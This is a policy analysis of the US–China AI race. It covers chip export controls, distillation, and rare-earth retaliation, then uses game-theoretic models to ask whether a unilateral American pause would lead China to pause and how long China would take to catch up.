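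Chip controls limit distillation only indirectly, by restricting the chips available to train the copying model. Distillation helps a follower keep up much more than get ahead, because the follower learns from the answers of a model that already exists. This may partly explain why Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones without passing them.

Even perfectly enforced export controls would leave China with some computing power for AI. Anthropic cites a study that found that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. For computing power installed since 2022, the US advantage is already about seven to one.

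### Did the controls create the drive for self-reliance?

Critics of the controls often say that they pushed China into building its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that China had begun years earlier. The dates support Anthropic's claim that the effort began before the controls, but they are also consistent with the critics' view that the controls then pushed it further.

| Date | Chinese step | American restrictions shortly before |
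|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First national chip fund, about 139 billion yuan | None comparable |
| 2015 | "Made in China 2025" plan, with targets for domestic chips | None comparable |
| October 2019 | Second chip fund, about 204 billion yuan | Ban on unlicensed sales to Huawei, May 2019 |
| May 2024 | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan | Controls of October 2022 and October 2023 |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" | Memory controls of December 2024 |

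The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second, so China was already spending heavily before October 2022 and increased its spending faster afterwards. Some of that increase would have happened without the export controls, because chip factories get more expensive with every generation and AI made chips more valuable everywhere.

The bigger change was among customers. State funds could pay for factories, but they could not make Alibaba or Tencent choose worse chips while Nvidia's were on sale. Now these companies buy from Huawei, which expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, 2026). Large orders also fund Huawei's research and give more engineers experience with its chips, which government grants had not done.

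Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share of the Chinese market vary widely. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, has said that it is zero, while TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the research firm IDC's figures for the first half of the year. Huang may have meant new legal sales of advanced chips, while IDC counts the market more broadly. More important here, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips hold more than half of the domestic market, but developers still prefer Nvidia's for training their most advanced models.

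China's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that its drive for self-reliance would now continue even if the controls ended, but officials disagreed over whether the purchases would deepen China's dependence. Lee describes a split between "security hawks", who will accept American chips only as a short-term bridge, and "development boosters", who want computing power now. The August deliveries suggest that the boosters have gained a little influence. The two groups disagree only over where the chips should come from, and neither wants less AI.

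### What a longer lead would buy

The best case for the controls is that they could keep China behind even if it wants AI as much as ever. Anthropic argues that if the United States blocked chip smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. An American model released that year would have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Developers could spend longer on safety tests without worrying that a rival would overtake them, and governments would have time to write rules. Anthropic also expects that this lead would give Washington "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance.

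A lead of that length would be two to four times the present one, and past experience gives little reason to expect chip controls alone to produce it. Anthropic replies that computing power is about to matter more. Laboratories use it to run experiments that produce better methods, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research. If that continues, a country with several times the computing power will improve its models faster each year. If most new methods still reach China within months, the gap will grow much more slowly. The claim about time depends mainly on which of these happens.

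The claim about bargaining is weaker. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. The benefits of joining would gradually draw in other countries, ideally the whole world. Amodei supports two bills in Congress as a start. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to copy American limits on chipmaking machines, and the OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced chips to China.

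But coalition members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and the Chinese government regards AI surveillance as essential to its security. The coalition is therefore a serious threat to Beijing, with very little to offer it. Amodei also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A Chinese official who believed this would spend whatever it took to catch up rather than wait to be offered terms.

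Leverage also requires that China badly want what the United States is withholding, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were "notably absent" from the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May, partly because China felt less urgency about getting relief. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that the summit was mainly meant to reaffirm both sides' promise not to escalate export controls, and that they failed to do so. In his view, the subject was absent because it was too difficult.

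China's reaction in November to a new US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips suggests it still values American chips, at least the ones it rents. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they parted without resolving the chip dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). If Chinese leaders expect new restrictions even while relations are warm, they have less reason to trust an American promise to lift restrictions in exchange for limits on AI.

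The leverage should also shrink as Chinese chips improve, though probably not soon. Huawei's chips are replacing Nvidia's much more slowly for training frontier models than for running finished ones, so through 2028 the United States can still withhold chips that China's leading laboratories need. The United States may lose that leverage by the mid-2030s if China has its own advanced lithography by then.

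### Rare earths

China has similar leverage over the United States. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in powerful magnets, electronics and weapons, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began to require export licenses for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the magnets in electric cars and missiles. In October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. The October rules also called for case-by-case approval of exports of rare earths for making advanced chips.

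The United States made a concession within weeks. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the licensing it had introduced in April.

China's one-year pause on new rare earth controls was due to end in November 2026. On 9 November China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American rule on rented chips came a week later. China protested but did not cut off minerals in response. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported that by 24 November China had also extended, to 27 January, a separate pause on curbs affecting antimony and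 two materials used in semiconductors, gallium and germanium.

Triolo warns that "every control invites retaliation", and both sides could retaliate in early 2027. China must decide in January whether to let its mineral controls return. Foreign data centers with large Chinese customers have until 17 February to get American licenses, so Washington will be ruling on their applications at about the same time.

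## If the United States stopped first, would China have reason to stop too?

China has responded to American chip rules with its own restrictions on minerals. Some people who fear advanced AI hope that it would reciprocate restraint too, so that Chinese laboratories would stop training stronger models if American ones did. That depends on why China is building them. It might stop if its main motive is fear of the United States, but it would speed up if it saw a chance to get ahead.

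*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard account of a rivalry driven by fear. Jervis, an American political scientist, pointed out that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain saw it as a threat.

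Fear can also narrow the choices that officials consider. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author argued that Britain should build one because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia did, while if both countries did, Britain would have wasted some money but be no less safe. The author never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build one.

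Jervis uses two games to explain when such rivals can cooperate. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves his post to chase a rabbit. Each prefers stag to rabbit, so each will stay if he expects the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Showing that you intend to cooperate helps in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the other player just learns that he can safely betray you.

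### The payoffs from pausing and advancing

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that each decide whether to pause their work on more capable AI or to advance. Each country values survival itself at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. A country wins full control if it alone advances. If both pause or both advance, they split control equally, and each gets 2 for its share.

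A catastrophe would wipe out all of this value. The chance of one is 10% if neither country develops AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Gan calculates a country's payoff by multiplying the value it would have without a catastrophe by the chance of avoiding one, then subtracting the cost of its choice, which is 0.8 for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing.

| What happens | Calculation for China | China's payoff |
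|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Only China advances | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Only China pauses | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose the United States stops unconditionally, so that it stays stopped whatever China does. China then gets 2.5 if it stops too and 3.2 if it keeps advancing, so it keeps advancing. It would do the same if the United States kept advancing, because it would get 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by stopping. The American pause therefore doesn't change China's choice, but it raises China's payoff from 1.0 to 3.2. The American payoffs are the same with the roles reversed, so the pause lowers the United States' payoff from 1.0 to 0.6.

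Gan assumed that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, so these numbers do not prove that they do. Gan calls the values illustrative and says that the figures for survival and control are not based on evidence. The numbers help identify which beliefs would have to change before China followed an American pause.

### Beliefs that would change China's choice

Suppose Chinese leaders thought that advancing alone carried a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%. Gan does not report this case, but Gan's formulas give China a payoff of 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2 for advancing alone. The payoff for a mutual pause would still be 2.5, so pausing would become China's best reply to an American pause. By the same calculation, the two choices have equal payoffs at a 34% risk, so an American pause would persuade China to stop only if its leaders put the risk above that level.

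Whether China would have reason to stop too depends on where people think the danger comes from. If it comes from haste, with two countries cutting corners to beat each other, an American pause makes China's work safer and so gives China a reason to continue. If it comes from the technology itself, one developer is about as dangerous as two, and once the United States had stopped, China alone would decide whether the world ran the risk.

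*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the think tank RAND, supports the second view with a model in which both countries suffer the same damage whether one of them hurries or both do. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4, and that a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a hurried one. Hurrying while the other is careful then raises a country's expected gain by 1.5. If the expected damage is greater than 1.5, each country does best to stay careful as long as the other does. But in every game in the paper, a country that expects its rival to hurry does best to hurry too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also finds that accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for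 cooperation.

How high the risk must be to persuade China to stop also depends on how bad its leaders think a catastrophe would be. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works this out in a simpler game. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster must exceed 50% before a mutual pause can hold. If disaster is nine times as bad, 10% is enough.

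Gan's baseline gives control four times the weight of survival, while many people would put survival first. But giving survival more weight does not necessarily make China more willing to follow. The table applies Gan's formulas to four sets of beliefs. Each pair of numbers shows China's payoff from pausing, then its payoff from advancing.

| What Chinese leaders believe | If the US pauses | If the US advances | China's best choice |
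|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 2.5 or 3.2 | 0.6 or 1.0 | Advance either way |
| Advancing alone carries a 40% risk | 2.5 or 2.2 | 0.4 or 1.0 | Do what the US does |
| Survival is worth 5, not 1 | 6.1 or 6.4 | 3.8 or 3.4 | Do the opposite of the US |
| Survival is worth 10, not 1 | 10.6 or 10.4 | 7.8 or 6.4 | Pause either way |

If survival is worth 5, China holds back while the United States races, because a second racer would make catastrophe too likely. In that case, an American pause would lead China to advance. If survival is worth 10, China pauses whatever the United States does. American restraint improves China's choice only if China would match whatever the United States did.

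Economic benefits would make China harder to persuade. Gan counts AI development purely as a cost, but Chinese officials expect it to bring growth. If that growth merely offset the cost of 0.8, China would not prefer to pause until the risk of advancing alone reached 50%.

China's position as the follower is a further obstacle. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race to superintelligence in which hurrying brings a 15% chance of losing control. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence for now, and the paper argues that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest. In the model, a country that pauses continues slowly and safely, so the leader will probably still reach superintelligence first if both pause.

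That detail makes the follower reluctant. The paper's formulas can be applied to two hostile states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. If the two are level, each will match the other's pause as long as it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If instead the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, the follower will match a pause only if it thinks losing control would be at least about 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, while the leader will match one however mild the danger. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when the leader pauses and the follower races. An American lead makes stopping safer for the United States but gives China less reason to stop too.

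### Why an unconditional pause gives little leverage

An unconditional pause leaves the United States with less to offer China in exchange for pausing. Suppose Washington instead promised to stay paused only as long as China did, and could tell at once if China broke the bargain. China would then get 1.0 from advancing, because the United States would race it, instead of the 3.2 it would get from advancing alone. A mutual pause would give China 2.5, so it would do better to keep to the bargain. The American threat to resume is believable in Gan's baseline, because the United States would get 1.0 by resuming and only 0.6 by waiting. The bargain's success would depend on how reliably each side could detect a breach.

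Political scientists call this approach reciprocity. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) describes it as a direct path to cooperation between players who meet repeatedly, provided they can tell cooperation from betrayal. Abraham and colleagues test a harsh version, in which both countries develop AI carefully until one of them races, and then both race forever. It works best when careful development brings greater benefits along the way than racing does and when artificial general intelligence is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Leaders who expected it within a year or two would have little future cooperation to lose by racing.

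The United States could still stop first without promising to stay stopped. Jervis recommends breaking a large exchange into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. For example, American laboratories might halt their largest training runs for three months and extend the halt only if Chinese laboratories halted theirs too. If China continued, the United States would have lost three months and learned something about Chinese intentions.

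Any American pause would also be easy to reverse. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and Roussel and colleagues note that their model omits the four-year presidential cycle. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. A president elected in November 2028 could end a pause just as quickly. If data centers keep growing while research is paused, as Gan assumes, American laboratories might restart with more computing power than they had when they stopped.

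The risk of reversal matters even if Chinese leaders already fear the technology. When advancing alone carries a 40% risk and China wants to do whatever the United States does, China should, by Gan's formulas, pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the American pause is real. If it pauses and the American pause is not real, its payoff is 0.4, the lowest in that game.

Outsiders would find it hard to be two-thirds sure that a country had stopped. Chinese officials could see that American companies had stopped releasing new models, but those companies already have stronger models they have not released. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles. A government that wanted to continue in secret could keep its best models inside a few guarded buildings.

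All these games also treat each country as a single decision-maker, but neither country is one. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google could continue, and China would see no American pause. If Washington ordered every company to stop but exempted the armed forces, Chinese planners would still face the part of American AI that worries them most. Chinese laboratories also compete with each other, so the American pause would have to persuade the Chinese government, which would then have to stop them all.

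### What an American pause might change in Beijing

The case for stopping first depends on whether doing so would change Chinese beliefs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no country is certain to race and that a rival is "substantially less likely to race" if the other country does not. They think a government that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary, creating the competition it feared. They take no position on what to do about a rival that would race regardless.

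A rival's incentive to stop depends heavily on whether it believes a race can bring lasting victory. The paper argues that such a victory is less likely than many people suppose, then gives each country 3 points if neither races and 3 points to a country that races alone. Once the United States had stopped, a rival with those payoffs would have no reason to prefer racing or stopping unless something about the pause itself favored one of them.

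An American pause might give China reason to stop by serving as evidence of danger. The United States has the most to lose by stopping, and its companies know more than anyone about the strongest models. If those companies gave up their lead and billions of dollars in revenue, Chinese leaders might conclude that the companies had found something alarming. Talk alone is less convincing, and Anthropic's proposal for a joint pause met with suspicion in China.

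An invented example shows how strong the evidence would have to be. Suppose Chinese leaders see a one-in-three chance that advanced AI is very dangerous. They put the risk of catastrophe from advancing alone at 50% if it is and 5% if it isn't, which averages to Gan's 20%. If the United States then stops, and they think it was three times as likely to do so in the dangerous case as in the safer one, their estimate rises to 32%, just short of the 34% at which China would pause. If they think it was six times as likely, their estimate rises to 39% and China pauses, provided nothing else in the game has changed.

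A pause would work as a warning only if Chinese leaders saw few other explanations for it. An election, a court ruling, an electricity shortage or public anger about lost jobs could each lead Americans to stop, and China would learn little about the technology from any of them. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the danger applied to their own models and not only to careless American ones. Publishing evidence of the danger and sharing safety research would help. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research to signal cooperative intentions, and they argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

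Even a convincing warning might not stop China immediately. Its best models are about six months behind America's, so if American laboratories stopped because of what they had seen in their newest models, China could believe them completely and still let its own companies catch up. The warning would give China a reason to accept a limit near the American level, but much less reason to stop below it.

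An American pause could also help cautious officials in Beijing, who find it harder to argue for safety rules while the US government talks of "global dominance". They could tell colleagues that such rules would no longer mean losing to the United States.

For China to stop too, its more cautious officials would need real influence over decisions about frontier AI, and so far there is little public evidence that they have it. Xi has spoken about loss of control but has not proposed slowing down. A US pause would also help the cautious officials' opponents, who could describe it as China's best chance to take the lead. Officials who think superintelligence is remote would probably find that argument more persuasive. Continued chip controls would strengthen it by suggesting that the United States still meant to keep China behind.

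The remaining possibility is that a pause would ease China's fear of American dominance. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They reason that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also risk a great-power war and loss of control. States that put survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate, on their account. Rendall and colleagues add that China might feel compelled to race to superintelligence if it came to believe the United States was doing so.

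Gan's formulas can be adapted to a China that cares only about avoiding domination. China would still value an equal share of control at 2, but would gain nothing more from full control. Advancing alone would then be worth only 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.6, compared with 2.5 for a mutual pause, even at Gan's original 20% risk. China would also need much less trust, because pausing would be the better choice if it were only about 31% sure that the American pause was real.

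This is the most favorable case for stopping first, and it requires that China's motive be mostly defensive. Jervis warns that states can mistake a defensive rival for an aggressive one or make the opposite error, as Britain did in the 1930s when it took Hitler for a leader with limited grievances. China's military reason for developing AI comes closest to being defensive, but it would weaken only if the American pause verifiably included the armed forces.

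## How long could the United States hold back before China caught up?

If the United States paused AI development and China did not, China would need about a year to catch up, according to an August 2026 estimate in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. That is roughly twice the present gap. The estimate assumes that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to American ones and would slow down if the Americans stopped. A comparison of the two countries' computing power suggests a shorter time, perhaps eight or nine months.

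### What American companies have held back so far

OpenAI has come closest to a real pause. Reuters reported that in September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in safety tests. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its top models that month, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". But its American competitors did not stop, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

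The US government has held back some models too. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that this summer Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders restricted who could use finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones.

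Nolan's article is about "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

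The companies have also argued against stopping alone. According to Fudan University, Anthropic wrote in its June proposal that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, because that laboratory would fall behind its competitors. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, from the same month, says that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI.

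Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with new safeguards before each step up. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that a week earlier Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic, replied that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders cannot compare the scores. He also warned that a cap on perplexity would push companies to improve their models in later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure.

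Anthropic has gone a little further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted to slow it down. Anthropic is delaying one large training run by six weeks, and will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would put off full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

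China learns little from any of this about what a national pause would look like, and it gains little time to catch up.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

If the United States stopped with a six-month lead, China could take longer than six months to catch up. Chinese developers now move quickly partly because they learn from American work, and they would have less and less left to learn from it as they closed the gap.

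In Gan's simple model, the follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount, *a*, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap, *G*. The follower therefore advances by *a* + δ*G* each month.

Suppose the leader stops when the gap is *G*₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed, and after *t* months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which gives the catch-up time:

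T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much as the follower's own research.

The raw lead is shorter than the catch-up time because it is the same gap divided by the follower's old speed, *a* + δ*G*₀. The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. Without diffusion the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio grows as the follower depends more on diffusion.

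Gan uses a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is therefore 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress. The table shows this case for China, with the gap measured in months of progress at China's speed before the halt.

| Months after the US stops | Gap left | China's speed, as a share of its old speed |
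|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

China closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first half of the year and the rest in the second. By the ninth month, the remaining gap is smaller than the differences among today's estimates of the gap. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But American officials who relied on public tests might not know when that was, so a cautious government would restart well before the end of the year.

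### Slowing down without stopping

The leader can keep its lead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. If the leader moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader first reaches the goal that ends the race.

In the six-month example, China's own research provides a fifth of its old speed, so the United States would have to maintain at least a fifth of its own to stay ahead. At half speed, its lead would shrink to about 2.2 months of progress and stay there. But if the United States later had to stop completely, China would catch up in about seven months. At a tenth of its old speed, the United States would lose the lead after about 16 months.

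Gan's full simulation adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. American companies start by devoting half their compute to capability research (work on stronger models). They keep their lead if they cut that share to about 0.9%, but at 0.5% China overtakes them after about 20 months. The United States therefore seems able to keep its lead for much longer by slowing drastically than by stopping completely, although near the 0.9% limit it would have almost no time to react if China sped up.

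### How much safer a one-year pause would be

The simulation starts when American AI has just become able to automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the starting milestone, so the results describe a pause at that point and may not apply to one today.

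If both countries race through this period, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month American pause cuts it to 29% if China keeps going and to 27% if China also pauses for that year. On these numbers, the United States could get nearly all the safety benefit of a one-year mutual pause by acting alone. It could not pause for longer than twelve months without China overtaking it.

The benefit comes mostly from what American laboratories do during the year. In the simulation, they shift compute from capability research to safety research. Under Gan's formulas, a year of this reduces the danger of AI at every later level of capability by almost nine-tenths, although the laboratories lose some of that gain by advancing faster once they restart. If they instead use the year only to serve customers, the chance of catastrophe is 71%.

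That is a problem for anyone planning a quick pause. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is to make companies use all their compute to serve customers, because an inspector can check this fairly easily. The Project would also like to require safety research but warns that regulators would struggle to tell it from capability research.

Some other rules raise the global chance of catastrophe in the simulation. The table shows that chance when China races and only the United States adopts the rule. In the middle column, the danger ends everywhere as soon as either country reaches the second milestone, perhaps because that country uses its AI to stop dangerous systems elsewhere. In the last column, each country remains dangerous until it reaches that milestone itself.

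| American policy | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| AI research done only with older models | 87% | 97% |

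A ceiling on monthly risk and a rule requiring researchers to use older models make American AI safer when Gan leaves China out of the simulation. When China is included, these policies raise global risk because they slow the United States mainly near the end, when AI is most capable. China then catches up, and both countries have very dangerous systems at the same time. Caps on research compute spread the delay more evenly.

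The AI Futures Project argued in August for slowing down late, when more capable AI could help with safety research. By December, Lifland preferred caps on research compute, at least for now. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, which is a mild version of the rule about older models. Gan's result is a reason to test how that wait would work against a rival that is racing, but it doesn't show that such a short wait would backfire.

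The last column of the table is the main reason for caution about the 29%. If Chinese AI stays dangerous after the Americans finish, a year's pause makes little difference, because Chinese developers in the model learn about safety only half as fast. If they adopt half of the Americans' safety progress, the 94% falls to 47%. An American pause would therefore protect people much better if the United States shared its safety research.

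The size of the benefit also depends on how fast AI improves. If the period between the milestones lasts 36 months, a well-timed American pause leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe. The simulation also starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that racing through the period carries a 75% risk even for a single country. Many researchers would reject that judgment, so the comparison between policies is more useful than any of the percentages.

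### Where the twelve months come from

The twelve-month catch-up time is also a judgment. The AI Futures Project gives it in a single sentence, next to an estimate that the raw lead is four to eight months, in a set of proposals that took "the better part of a week". Gan takes both figures as given and calculates from them that diffusion provides 80% of China's progress, so the 80% is not evidence that China would need a year. With a twelve-month catch-up, a raw lead of four months would imply that diffusion provides 94% of China's progress, and a lead of eight months would imply 58%.

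Gan also considers follower countries that rely more on their own research, with the leader still six months ahead at the start. A follower that gets 61% of its initial progress from diffusion catches up in 9.1 months. One that gets 41% takes 7.6 months, and one that gets none takes six months.

Computing power offers a rough check on which of these is closest to China. In the model, four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would need half the leader's compute to stay six months behind. China has about a seventh of the American total, so it is probably learning a good deal from the United States. But in Gan's main example, the follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, which seems far too little for China.

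If China has a seventh of the American compute, Gan's cases imply that diffusion accounts for a little under half of Chinese progress and that China would catch up in about eight months. China's largest data center has about 7% of the capacity of America's largest, and using that ratio instead gives a diffusion share of just over 60% and a catch-up time of about nine months. Both comparisons are crude. Many competing companies share China's chips, which would slow China down, but its engineers may get more out of each chip, which would speed it up.

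The American lead may be longer than six months. Ahmed's November article allowed for nine, which would raise the time China needs to catch up from eight or nine months to 12 to 14. If American companies stopped while holding unreleased models, China would also have further to go, and it could not copy those models without access to them.

### Would Chinese laboratories slow down too?

*America First*, a Substack post written soon after the July letter, argues that if Chinese progress depends on copying American progress, the United States might slow AI everywhere by slowing its own, without a treaty. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that if America slowed down, China would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

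The post presents the idea as speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. China's steady lag in recent years is consistent with the idea, but it could also be explained by China simply being good at using scarce chips. American progress has never stopped for months at a time, so nobody has seen how Chinese laboratories perform without a leader to follow.

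There is some evidence that Chinese laboratories could keep advancing without new American work to copy. *America First* itself credits them with several techniques that American laboratories have since adopted. Lambert attributed Kimi K3's success to scaling up known ingredients, and a laboratory that already has those ingredients can keep scaling. If American development halted, Chinese progress would most likely slow noticeably within months but continue. The slowdown would be delayed because Chinese laboratories could still copy the American models already on sale and use years of published research.

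*America First* also raises the possibility of slowing only what American companies make public while their internal research continues. Chinese developers would then have less to copy, and the United States would not give up its lead. But companies would still be building the dangerous systems, and China would have good reason to call the pause a trick.

In Gan's simulation, slowing diffusion would allow a longer American pause than cutting China's chips. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the longest possible pause from 12 months to about 15 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 18%. Slowing China's own research by a quarter allows a pause of 13.5 months and leaves a 24% risk. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that federal agencies help companies stop distillation and agree on ways to protect models from theft.

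Secrecy conflicts with sharing safety research, though. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. It expects some of that work to improve capabilities as much as putting another 5% of the companies' compute into capability research would. Chinese laboratories would get those improvements along with the safety methods.

### Whether a year is enough

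In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The United States could take about one year on its own. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

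Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland still thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

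Under that plan, American negotiators would have less than a year, and their position would weaken as they talked. In the twelve-month example, China would have closed more than half the gap by the sixth month, and sooner if it relies less on American work. Chinese officials would have a reason to prolong the talks if they preferred a freeze at equal strength to one that kept them behind.

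## What happened in the past when one rival held back first?

Since 1945 the United States has several times stopped something first and waited to see whether a rival would stop too. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy halted nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty within weeks. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union made deep cuts of its own. But after President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly built more of them. China has rarely followed an American halt, and it stopped nuclear tests almost four years after the United States did.

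Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed the best-known theory of how such steps could succeed. He thought the rivals' habit of answering each other's every move, which drove the arms race, could also reverse it. He presented the idea to a Harvard peace group in October 1961, as The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported. He published it the next year in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

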